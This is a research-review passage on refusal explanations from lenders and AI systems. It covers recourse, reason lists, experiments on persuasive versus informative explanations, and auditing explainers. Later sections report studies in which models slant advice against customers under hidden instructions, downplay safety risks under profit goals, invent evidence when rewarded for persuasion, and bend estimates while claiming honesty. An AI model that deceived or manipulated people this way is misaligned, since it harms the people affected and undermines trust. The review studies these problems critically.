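Choosing the "smallest" change is also difficult because software has to put income and time in a job on one scale. It typically bases the scale on the spread of values in the training data. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could recommend different changes to the same applicant. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for her. She may be unable to wait six months if she needs the car to get to work, while someone else could wait easily. She may also have reasons to change jobs, such as better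 health insurance, that the lender doesn't know about.

The lender's rules can also change while the applicant waits. Barocas and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated change gets the loan even if the lender has since replaced its model. A lender unwilling to promise that could at least state in the letter how long it will apply the current limits.

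A scoring model may also respond to a change in unexpected ways. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) found that a model they had trained on public credit data could reward a lower income, which Barocas and colleagues thought unrealistic for a real credit model. For one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. Another applicant was using 99% of the available credit and would have been approved at 66%, but not at 55%. A bank would probably have prevented such behaviour in its own model, but if it has not, a letter that gives only "credit utilisation" as a reason could lead someone to pay off too much debt and be refused again.

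Barocas and colleagues also point out that lenders set interest rates as well as refusing loans. In its letter, a lender may tell a careful borrower how to qualify for an expensive loan that she would never accept, and it could choose to describe whichever loan earned it the most. They want organisations to disclose how they choose what to include in an explanation, and suggest considering a legal duty to act in the person's interests, like the one lawyers owe their clients. To tailor its advice better, the lender would have to learn about her health, family and plans. That would intrude on her privacy, even though the aim is to respect her choices, and an adviser who works for her would be better placed to hold that information.

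### Short lists of reasons

*Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B, suggests giving no more than four reasons for a refusal. If someone was refused under five independent rules, a letter that kept to four reasons would leave one out, and the person could act on everything in the letter and still be refused.

For rule systems, the conflict between listing every reason and keeping to four is smaller than it looks, because the limit of four is only advice and complete lists will often be short anyway. Of the 186 sampled refusals with two or more independent reasons in Arunkumar V's study, 152 had only two or three.

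A harder case is a lender that scores applications first and then has an employee review those that pass. The commentary requires the reasons to come from the stage the applicant failed. An applicant who fails the scoring could fix every problem listed in her letter, and the employee could still refuse her for reasons she was never told about. The lender cannot give reasons from a review that did not take place, but it can tell her that there is a second stage and what it covers.

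Short lists of reasons for scoring models' decisions often contain nothing that would help an applicant get approved. Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets and used SHAP, the attribution method described earlier, to produce lists of up to four reasons. They then checked whether changing any one listed fact alone could lead to approval. For one model of home equity loans, 77% of the lists contained no such fact.

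SHAP caused only some of these failures. Of the people this model refused, 41% could have got approval by changing one fact, 37% would have had to change at least two, and 22% could not have got it at all. So 59% of the lists would have failed the test whatever they contained. For about 45% of the people who could have got approval by changing one fact, the SHAP list included none of the facts that would have worked.

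Cheon and colleagues would instead choose facts by a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to a fact that would lead to approval. Suppose an applicant has three loans and could reduce them to two, one or none. If the model would approve her after two of those three changes, the number of loans scores 2/3. If finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, that scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she cannot change it. The list includes only facts that score above 0.

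An explanation that covers only what an applicant can change is useful as advice but incomplete, because it leaves out unchangeable facts that the applicant may need to contest the decision. A lender can provide both by giving the principal reasons first and then, under a separate heading, a change or combination of changes that it has tested on its own system.

For eligibility decisions, Arunkumar V recommends naming every reason, or at least telling the person that more than one applies. The second option is a poor substitute because it would tell the housing family that reducing its assets might not be enough, but not what else to do. It makes more sense for decisions about access to computer systems, where a full list could help an attacker.

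### When no change would help

Some people cannot get approval whatever they do. In Arunkumar V's programs, the request and the facts that the study treated as unchangeable alone guaranteed refusal in 45% of the refusals with several reasons for food assistance, 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing. These are shares of combinations, not of applicants. The study did not measure whether models tell people that no change would help.

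A deployer needs proof before it tells someone that nothing they can do would change the decision. Failing to find a helpful change is not proof, because ordinary search methods can overlook changes that would work, as Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues explain in *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023). These methods can also propose impossible changes, such as adding two years to an account's history without making its owner two years older. Kothari and colleagues instead list every set of facts that the person could reach and run the model on each. If the list is complete and the model refuses every set, the person cannot change the decision. If the list is incomplete and the model refuses everything on it, the method cannot settle the question.

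In one of their invented examples, the most accurate model refuses a loan to everyone who is over 60 and has applied before. Nobody can change either fact, so all 42 people in that group are permanently shut out, including 15 who would have repaid. Their method normally uses only limits that apply to everyone, such as people not getting younger. If it finds that no change would help an applicant, that result is therefore reliable, but a helpful change it finds may be one that this applicant cannot make.

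A lender can look for groups of applicants who would have no way to get approved before it refuses anyone. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) extends the check from individuals to whole regions of possible applicants. On the home equity data, Cheon and colleagues found that 22% to 53% of refused applicants had no way to get approved, depending on the type of model.

When no change a person could make would alter the decision, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and notifying the developers or regulators. They worry, reasonably, that a list of reasons would give false hope. But American lenders have to give reasons on request, and such a person has the most to gain from finding an error in her file. The letter should give the reasons and make clear that they are not advice.

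An explanation also has to be right about what is permanent. eCFR's *Subpart B—Admission* (2001), the admission rules for public housing, permanently bars a household if any member has been convicted of making methamphetamine in federally assisted housing. Arunkumar V treats that conviction as unchangeable. But the rules also let an agency require a family to exclude the member responsible as a condition of admission, so the rest of the household may still be admitted if they accept a painful separation. Another bar, for eviction over drug-related crime, normally ends after three years, or earlier if the person completes a rehabilitation programme. A letter could therefore be wrong to call either refusal final.

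The same rules require the agency to tell applicants why they are ineligible and to offer an informal hearing if they ask for one. Before refusing a household over a criminal record, the agency must also provide a copy of the record and a chance to dispute it. These details belong in the letter, because correcting a mistake in the record may be the only way to change the result.

A student aid office could write to someone who has applied for a Pell Grant, a federal grant for undergraduates:

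> We cannot give you a Pell Grant because our records show that you already have a bachelor's degree. Changes to your income or your course would not affect this. If you do not have a degree, please send us a letter from the college by 30 June and we will review our decision. You can still apply for a federal student loan, which has different rules.

Recourse validity doesn't apply to the last sentence, because the student would be asking for something else. An aid office should still include it after checking that she qualifies for the loan.

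## Measuring whether an explanation persuades beyond its accuracy

Joan Petrie's lender could send her a letter with true reasons and tested advice, and still assure her that the refusal protects her from borrowing too much. Her accepting the refusal does little harm if it is right, but if the lender has counted a loan she already repaid, her acceptance leaves the mistake in place. The share of people who accept a letter therefore means little unless we also know which decisions were wrong.

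### Crossing right and wrong decisions with different letters

To separate persuasion from information, researchers collect some decisions they know are right and some they know are wrong. They randomly assign readers to different kinds of explanation and compare how often each group accepts the right decisions and the wrong ones.

Suppose a lender tests three letters this way, using equal numbers of right and wrong refusals. The first letter only announces the refusal. The second adds a warm, fluent account of why the refusal makes sense. The third lists the facts, figures and limits that the lender used. The results are invented:

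| Letter | Accept a right refusal | Accept a wrong refusal | Accept overall | Judge the refusal correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Fluent account | 75% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| Facts and figures | 75% | 35% | 55% | 70% |

The fluent account raises acceptance by 15 points whether the refusal is right or wrong. This equal rise is the warning sign, because readers would respond this way if the added text made the lender sound sensible but gave them nothing to check. A lender that counted only complaints would choose the letter with the fluent account. It would also see no benefit in the third letter, which helps readers far more than the bare refusal but has the same overall acceptance.

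The share of correct judgments can mislead too, because most real refusals are probably right. If 90% were right, readers of the bare refusal would judge 59% of cases correctly and readers of the fluent account 71%, even though the second group would be no better at telling right refusals from wrong ones. Studies should therefore always report the acceptance rates for right and wrong refusals separately.

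Equal rises are harder to interpret near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move. Psychologists deal with this by using a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(acceptance of right decisions) − z(acceptance of wrong decisions)

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on the normal curve. The three letters score 0.25, 0.29 and 1.06, so the fluent account barely changes readers' ability to tell the decisions apart.

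Acceptance is only one of the outcomes worth measuring. A reader may reject a decision out of anger without finding anything wrong with it, so the researchers should also ask her to name the error. They should measure appeals separately, because a reader who has found the error may still not appeal.

### A test with exam answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran the experiment closest to this design, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed 125 high school graduates problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each one judged correctly. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

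| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments increase acceptance regardless of whether the answer is right. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped participants tell the two apart about as much as the arguments for and against did.

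People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments by 25 people, so a difference of 7 points could easily be chance. The format is still worth trying in a refusal letter. Petrie's lender could add a sentence on what would make its decision wrong, such as a listed debt that she has already repaid.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was lower with the one-sided argument (43.9%) than with no explanation (47.3%) because participants who saw the argument accepted many more of the right answers. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate for wrong decisions is therefore the better measure for judging letters, since someone whose refusal is wrong gains nothing when other people accept correct decisions.

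Participants' ratings of helpfulness were misleading. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though a different model had written the one-sided arguments after the AI had answered. When participants called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

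### Narratives written to persuade

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. They gave 320 people short records of strangers and asked whether each person earned more than a certain amount, or whether each student had passed a course. Participants also saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw the predictions without explanations. The others also read explanations that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

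The researchers expected stronger persuasion to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the type of explanation accounted for only about 1% of the variation left after removing the effects of other factors. Reliance did differ, with the type of explanation accounting for about 3%. But only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above the level for a prediction with no explanation. The extremely persuasive ones had a weaker effect, and their exaggerated language may have put readers off.

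People followed a fairly accurate model more often but did not become more accurate, though relying more on such a model would normally help. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and readers follow it 5 points more often, equally for right and wrong predictions. They gain 3.5 points of accuracy from the right predictions and lose 1.5 from the wrong ones, a net gain of 2. An exploratory analysis suggests that the study found no such gain because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. A gain of 2 points would also be hard to detect in a study of this size.

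Two other exploratory results count slightly against persuasive text. Readers spent the most time on the extremely persuasive explanations. In the two groups that read persuasive text, 23% to 24% of people outperformed the AI, compared with 30% to 31% in the other two groups, though this difference was not significant.

The neutral explanations are the most important part of the study for a deployer. Removing emotional language from a letter would not be enough to make it safe, because an ordinary fluent explanation can make people rely more on a decision without helping them judge it.

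### Deceptive and baseless explanations

GPT-4o wrote those explanations to support its own predictions. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that argued for something false. 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, and about half of the labels were wrong. Some participants also received an explanation with each label, and all participants could revise their ratings.

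A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, more than 40% in each case. Most of the combined effect therefore came from the label.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is weaker because it was not part of their registered plan, and because honest explanations will often confirm what people already think, which leaves less to change.

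Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less susceptible to deceptive explanations, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading one. Poor logic reduced the effect, with belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not support its label. The trivia results need more caution because one of the paper's printed examples reverses true and false. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although the box really is orange.

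Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations designed to sustain trust in wrong answers. They varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations, and 205 people rated their trust in 40 quiz answers, 30 of them wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The explanations that sustained trust best did not look manipulative, so a deployer cannot rely on staff to recognise a misleading letter by its style.

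The paper's main result is that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. But these averages cover only the roughly 65% of responses in which participants said their rating came mainly from the explanation. People who find an explanation convincing are more likely to say this, so leaving out the other responses probably hides some distrust. Across all responses, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones.

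The study also had no condition without an explanation. Trust in wrong answers stayed high, but the study cannot show how much of that trust the explanations created. The researchers had discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand, which would make the problem look worse than it is for unfiltered explanations.

On easy questions, participants' trust fell from 4.98 for right answers to 3.69 for wrong ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. People with a bachelor's or master's degree lowered their trust by nearly 0.6 points when the answer was wrong, while those with less formal education lowered it by 0.2. If the same holds for refusal letters, a persuasive explanation would do the most harm to people who already find it hardest to challenge an institution.

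*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) found much less effect on behaviour. The researchers asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last, then showed them predictions supposedly made by an AI from the artist, country and lyrics. No such AI existed, and the researchers had made half of the predictions wrong. Half of the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of each song.

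Participants in both groups switched to the AI's answer in only about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Ten people without explanations and seven with them switched at least once. Only 31 people completed the trust scale, which ran from −2 to 2. The median was −0.55 without explanations and −0.22 with them. None of the differences in switching or in opinions of the AI was significant, so the study is only weak evidence that baseless explanations can raise stated trust without changing what people do.

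Its written comments are more informative. No participant pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo, which could not be inferred from the lyrics and few details the system had. A reader of a refusal letter is no more likely to notice that a stated reason refers to something the decision system never received.

### Prompts, tone and judges that are models

Testing every letter on people is slow, so a deployer may want to use a language model as the reader instead. Lukassen and colleagues did this in their energy study, where narratives had not helped models judge how far off a forecast was. In another test, the researchers corrupted the input data for half of the cases and asked the models to decide whether each forecast was reliable. Without a narrative, the models accepted 95% of the sound forecasts and 70% of the corrupted ones. With a narrative, they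 accepted 98% and 85%.

Lukassen and colleagues say the models became less able to flag unreliable forecasts, since the detection rate fell from 30% to 15%. But by the sensitivity measure above, the models told reliable and unreliable forecasts apart about as well with the narrative (1.08) as without it (1.12). They mainly became more likely to accept any forecast, reliable or not, the same pattern as with the fluent letter in the invented table.

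The researchers also gave the models narratives written about a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no narrative, 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with a mismatched one. They conclude that adding text raises confidence regardless of its content. They may be right, but the increases are small, and the one for mismatched narratives just missed statistical significance. Swapping explanations is still a good control for a study with people. If readers are as satisfied with reasons from someone else's file as with reasons from their own, their satisfaction isn't evidence that the reasons informed them.

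A short instruction can change an explanation's tone. In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Oshchepkov and Tommasel had models explain film and music recommendations under several prompts. Two of the prompts contained the same information about the user, but one also told the model to write in the voice of a critic. Explanations in the critic's voice scored about 0.3 points higher for persuasiveness on a five-point scale, and slightly lower for transparency.

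These scores come from GPT-4.1-mini, not readers. It gave nearly identical scores for persuasiveness and satisfaction throughout, so it probably did not distinguish between them. It also gave higher scores to explanations that described a process that had not taken place. One system recommended whatever was most popular. On the music data, a fixed sentence stating this scored 1.01 for transparency. The critic's version scored 3.40 because a model could connect the song to the listener's tastes, although those tastes had played no part in the recommendation.

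A judge like this might well score the letter that blamed Petrie's missed card payment above one that gave the lender's actual rules. Model judges can help compare drafts for tone, but a deployer should not treat their scores for transparency or persuasiveness as evidence of how a letter affects its readers.

### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about whether explanations persuade people, and much of the disagreement comes from the different tasks they used. Danry's participants could move a slider by a fraction of a point, while Spillner's had to reverse an earlier answer to show any change. A small loss of confidence would show up in the first experiment but not the second. Deciding whether to appeal is more like Spillner's task, since a person either sends the appeal or doesn't.

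In the song-contest study, the group given explanations reported somewhat more trust but did not follow the AI more often. Fan and colleagues measured only stated trust, so their results do not show that people would have acted on the wrong answers.

Participants' ability to check the output probably matters most. In the exam study, people who said they knew the answer judged 80% of cases correctly without an explanation, compared with 47% for people who said they couldn't solve the problem. When Fan's participants relied on their own knowledge, their trust was 1.29 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people with more trust in the AI used its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence less (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, and they don't show whether trust led people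 to skip the evidence or skipping it led them to trust the AI more.

The explanations also differed in quality. Danry and Fan selected theirs to be convincing, while Spillner and colleagues deliberately weakened theirs by building them around random lyrics. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each case whether they had been right, so they could learn when to distrust the AI. Even without such feedback, average trust in Fan's study fell from 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, most of which had wrong answers. Petrie, by contrast, gets one letter and may never learn whether it was right unless she appeals.

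On this evidence, a fluent explanation often makes readers somewhat more willing to go along with an AI system. The danger is greatest when they have no other way to check it. There is only weak evidence that a deliberately persuasive tone adds to this effect.

### Advisers, bystanders and people affected

Almost none of the participants had anything to lose from the decisions they judged.

| Study | Who judged | Their role |
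|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | 125 people | Checked an AI's exam answers |
| Marusich and colleagues | 320 people | Judged strangers with an AI's advice |
| Danry and colleagues | 1,192 people | Rated headlines and trivia as bystanders |
| Fan and colleagues | 205 people | Rated an AI's quiz answers |
| Spillner and colleagues | 80 people | Guessed contest results with an AI's advice |
| Lukassen and colleagues | 2 language models | Stood in for lay readers |
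| Oshchepkov and Tommasel | 1 language model | Scored explanations |

The survey about Kim's refused loan did concern a person affected by a decision, but it measured only perceived fairness.

An affected person could be easier or harder to persuade than these participants. Petrie knows which loans she has repaid, so she resembles the people who could solve the exam problem. She also wanted the loan, so she has a reason to look for mistakes. But she knows no more than anyone else about the lender's rules or how its model treats other applicants. Contesting the refusal will also take time, whereas participants only had to click "incorrect". The studies are therefore probably a better guide to how she would react to a false account of the system than to a wrong figure from her own file.

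The closest thing to a measure of appeals comes from business research. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that customers rejected by an algorithm were less likely to contact customer support if the company explained the purpose behind the decision, even in general terms. The share who completed a purchase did not fall. The article presents this as a benefit to both the company and its customers, which it may be if the explanation answered the question those customers would have asked. But some of them may have dropped a valid complaint, and the company cannot detect this by counting contacts unless it also checks which rejections were mistaken.

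The customers' behaviour also fits Kolářová and Schmude's expectation that a stated purpose would make some refusals easier to accept. A deployer that adds a purpose to its letters should therefore check whether justified complaints fall as well as unjustified ones.

Two other experiments involve decisions closer to those this report covers. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, tested ways to explain AI's role in credit decisions and scored participants' answers as correct or incorrect. RAND, an American research institute, ran a survey experiment on whether people would be willing to challenge bad algorithmic decisions about employment and unemployment through legal channels. Far more people would probably say they would challenge a decision than actually do, given that patients contest few insurance denials.

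None of these studies counted real appeals separately for right and wrong decisions, so they don't show whether a persuasive letter stops people from contesting refusals that a review would have reversed.

### Running the test on refusal letters

Petrie's lender could start with volunteers. Each would receive an invented applicant's payslips, loan statements and job contract, so that they know what a real applicant would know. They would then read one of several refusal letters and decide whether to accept the refusal. Half of the refusals would contain an error that the documents reveal. The lender should pay volunteers for each error they correctly identify, and ask those who object to write the appeal, since ticking a box marked "I would appeal" takes no effort.

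Some of the letters should give false reasons for a correct refusal, like the one that blamed the missed card payment. An applicant who accepts that letter is right about the outcome but wrong about what to do next, so the lender should also ask volunteers what they would change before applying again. Palod and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw only one at a time, which is also how people receive refusal letters.

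A trial with real applicants would be more informative, but the lender cannot ethically send someone a refusal it knows is wrong. It can instead randomly assign two lawful and truthful versions of the letter and wait until the appeal period ends. Independent staff who don't know which letter each person received then review a random sample of the refusals, including those that nobody contested. The lender corrects every error they find, most of which would otherwise have gone uncorrected.

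Such a trial has to be large. Suppose 30% of wrongly refused applicants appeal after the plain letter and 20% after the fluent one. The lender needs about 290 wrong refusals for each letter to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 5% of its refusals are wrong, staff would have to review about 5,800 refusals for each letter to find that many. With appeal rates as low as those in the federal insurance data, even a large insurer would struggle to run the trial, and more of the evidence would have to come from tests with volunteers.

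The lender should decide in advance which result would rule out a letter. A fall in appeals against correct refusals saves everyone time. If appeals against wrong refusals fall too, the lender should withdraw the letter, even if readers say they are satisfied with it.

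## Auditing explanations when the explainer benefits from their acceptance

A lender saves money when people accept its refusals, including the wrong ones. Most of the tests described so far assume that the lender wants to know whether its letters are accurate and complete. If it doesn't, someone else has to check the letters, and that person needs to know how much freedom the lender had in writing them.

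### Opposed interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial situations. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants the same thing as the doctors who use it, so it tries to give them the most useful explanation it can. A bank that refuses a loan expects that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an incentive to give one she can't contest. A bank that dealt with the same applicant for years would lose her trust if its explanations kept turning out false, but most applicants receive only one letter.

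The bank doesn't need to lie. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only many defensible summaries of how it behaves around one person's file. They studied methods that compute an explanation after the decision, such as SHAP, and identified four choices that affect the result:

- The method. For the same person and the same model, SHAP gave a large weight to the first fact in the file, while another method gave the largest weight to the ninth.
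- The method's settings. LIME, a common alternative to SHAP, fits a simple model to the decisions on slightly altered copies of the file, so its results depend on how many copies it makes and how much weight it gives to the more distant ones. Searches for counterfactuals depend on how they measure the size of a change. In a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
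- The exact model. Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes patients, yet SHAP could give different reasons where they agreed. For a typical credit applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.
- The reference data, meaning the group with which SHAP and some other methods compare the person.

A worked example shows how much the reference data can matter. Suppose Joan Petrie tries a third lender, which refuses anyone whose risk its scoring model estimates at 20% or more. Her estimate is 32%. Her low income and a default that the lender has wrongly recorded both count against her. The model also uses the rate of missed payments in her postcode. Assume that the effects add up and that the groups below are otherwise alike.

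| Comparison group | Average risk | Income | Recorded default | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 12% | +6 | +9 | +5 |
| Applicants from her postcode | 17% | +6 | +9 | 0 |
| Applicants from her postcode with a recorded default | 26% | +6 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 32%, so each passes the usual completeness check for an attribution table. The lender can choose the last group and report that only income raised her risk. Regulation B also leaves lenders some choice of comparison group.

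Earlier research had shown that a model's owner could manipulate its explanations. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues used the word "fairwashing" for explaining a biased model with a simple set of rules that mostly reproduces its decisions but looks fairer. The next year Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but showed no bias on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. According to Fan and colleagues, Lakkaraju had also shown that someone could craft explanations of a conventional model to mislead experts. These methods all took deliberate effort, but Bordt and colleagues add that a deployer can also get a convenient explanation through ordinary technical choices that an outsider would struggle to call wrong. They demonstrated this on public datasets and did not show that any lender had done it.

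### Whether testing explanations adds anything

Bordt and colleagues also claim that testing explanations adds little to testing decisions. Even to check whether an explanation matches the model, an examiner has to be able to run the model on cases of her choice. They argue that an examiner who can do that should ignore the explanations and look for discrimination in the decisions directly. With the source code and training data, she could confirm that the lender had run its explanation method properly, but there would still be no uniquely correct explanation to compare with the lender's.

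This is good advice for finding discrimination, but it is too dismissive of explanations. Testing the lender's decisions shows how it treats applicants, but not what it tells them. A lender could pass every fairness test and still hide from thousands of applicants that their files showed a default, so those whose records were wrong couldn't correct them. Even when no explanation is uniquely correct, an examiner can catch a false one, such as the letter citing Petrie's missed card payment as the reason, and can count the true reasons a letter leaves out.

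### From tables to language models

Bordt and colleagues limited their technical argument to tabular data, in which each person is a row of facts such as age and income. If a language model only puts an attribution table into words, the lender still has all four choices and can also choose the emphasis and wording.

If a language model made the decision and explains itself, the lender can choose the prompt, the length of the letter and the model that writes it, rather than a reference group. It can also generate many drafts and send the most convenient one. Zaman and Srivastava sampled a model repeatedly and found that it mentioned a hint in some attempts and not in others, which suggests that this would often work. Here too, the explanation probably depends on the exact model, since two language models can agree on a refusal and give different grounds. A written explanation also allows more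 freedom than a table. In a study by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 cited the same debt ratio when refusing "Miguel Garcia" and when approving him.

The conflict of interest does not depend on the technology at all.

### A slanted letter without a false sentence

The third lender might write to Petrie:

> We cannot approve your application. Your take-home pay of $3,000 a month is low for a loan of this size, and this counted against you.

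Both sentences are true. But if only her income counted against her, her estimated risk would be 18% and the lender would approve the loan. If a pay rise removed the effect of her income and nothing else changed, the estimate would be 26% and the lender would refuse her again. The letter mentions the one ground she can't dispute. It omits the default, which she could disprove with a bank statement, and the postcode, which might support a complaint of discrimination.

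In the United States, this letter would probably violate Regulation B because it leaves out a principal reason. But she would have to learn about the default before she could complain about the omission.

Omissions like these do not prove that anyone meant to mislead her. The models that Arunkumar V tested had nothing to gain from hiding a rule, and they still left out grounds that were enough for a refusal. Arunkumar V also compared each explanation with the same number of facts drawn at random from the true reasons. The random draws offered recourse more often than the explanations from all 11 small open models, by up to 26 percentage points, while the commercial models did about as well as the draws. A small model probably describes one reason in full, where a random draw would include facts from several. An auditor who finds the same ground missing from many letters therefore has to establish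 what the explainer would have left out even with nothing to gain.

### Slant from the deployer's instructions

The deployer writes the system prompt, standing instructions that the affected person never sees. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, measured how such instructions change a model's advice. They recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer, then told that model to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as a reason.

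The instruction raised the share of replies that pushed the chosen option, from 14% to 54% across the nine open models. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only one of all 15 models that almost never followed it.

Jiang and colleagues also trained software to tell whether a push came from an instruction or from the model's own preference. It did this well when the instruction was overt, with an AUROC of 0.95 on the open models (0.5 is chance). When the model was also instructed to hide the goal and sound neutral, the score fell to 0.61 on those models and 0.53 on commercial ones. When the model was instructed to give only plain facts, the score was 0.48. Training the software on several styles of instruction raised the 0.53 to 0.84, but an auditor would need examples that resemble the lender's style. Lenders tend to write refusal letters as plain facts, so an auditor who has only the letter probably can't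 tell whether instructions shaped it.

This evidence is indirect because the customers were asking for advice before making a choice, and nobody had refused them anything. *The Profit Alignment Problem* also provides only indirect evidence, because it studied internal reports.

In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), eight models reviewed documents about possible safety problems at an invented manufacturer. For some reviews, they also received a paragraph that made profit their primary objective and warned them against both needless alarms and missed risks. The paragraph cut the share of reviews that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of cases with or without the paragraph, but rated the risk as less severe when they received it. In a follow-up with four of the models, a safety objective caused no comparable shift. The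 effect varied greatly between models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was unaffected on the main measure. If the same thing happens in lending, a model with a profit objective might play down a doubt about Petrie's default when it summarises her file, before anyone drafts a letter.

A model may favour the person it reports to even if the deployer states no objective. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) changed only whom a model reported to. The models advised a company on whether to cut an investment, and in some versions the cut would earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. The bonus raised the recommended cut by 8.1 points when the model reported to the chief executive and by 4.3 points when it reported to an outside auditor. The 3.8-point difference falls just short of the usual level of statistical significance, but a follow-up gives clearer support. In it, the model always reported to the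 chief executive, and the bonus raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when it went to the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it went to a colleague. A model that a lender describes as working for its collections department might likewise favour that department, though nobody has tested this with refusal letters.

### Slant from training

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward explanations for pleasing people. According to Jiang and colleagues, Williams and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on human feedback learned to target the users who were easiest to manipulate. A deployer that trains its explainer on customer satisfaction could cause a milder version of this problem, since the laypeople Feustel and colleagues tested preferred the less accurate answers.

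Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded small models only for changing a reader's mind. Each model played the prosecutor in historical London criminal trials, using a fixed list of evidence, and another language model played a juror. Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutor invented about one claim per trial at first and more than six after 100 training steps. The training also made coercive language more common. Honest logical arguments were associated with larger changes of mind too, but the reward did not depend on whether an argument was honest or invented.

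Some of the inventions were not deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether an invented claim was true, the models often accepted it, and they got worse at recognising inventions as training went on. A deployer therefore can't rely on the explainer to report its own false statements. Improving the models' ability to detect inventions did not reliably make them more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, clean examples and penalties for misconduct worked better.

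This evidence about what a reward can do comes from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a simulated reader. It doesn't show that companies trained current commercial models this way, or that those models slant refusal letters.

### Slant from the model's own aims

A model might also favour an outcome that neither the deployer nor the reader asked for. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one run, a good cause would benefit if the answer was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate to 36 million, while repeatedly saying it was giving its honest best guess.

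In a more realistic test, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes them, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its maker, Google. Betley and colleagues infer the models' values from their behaviour, acknowledge that these inferences could be wrong, and describe many of the effects as small.

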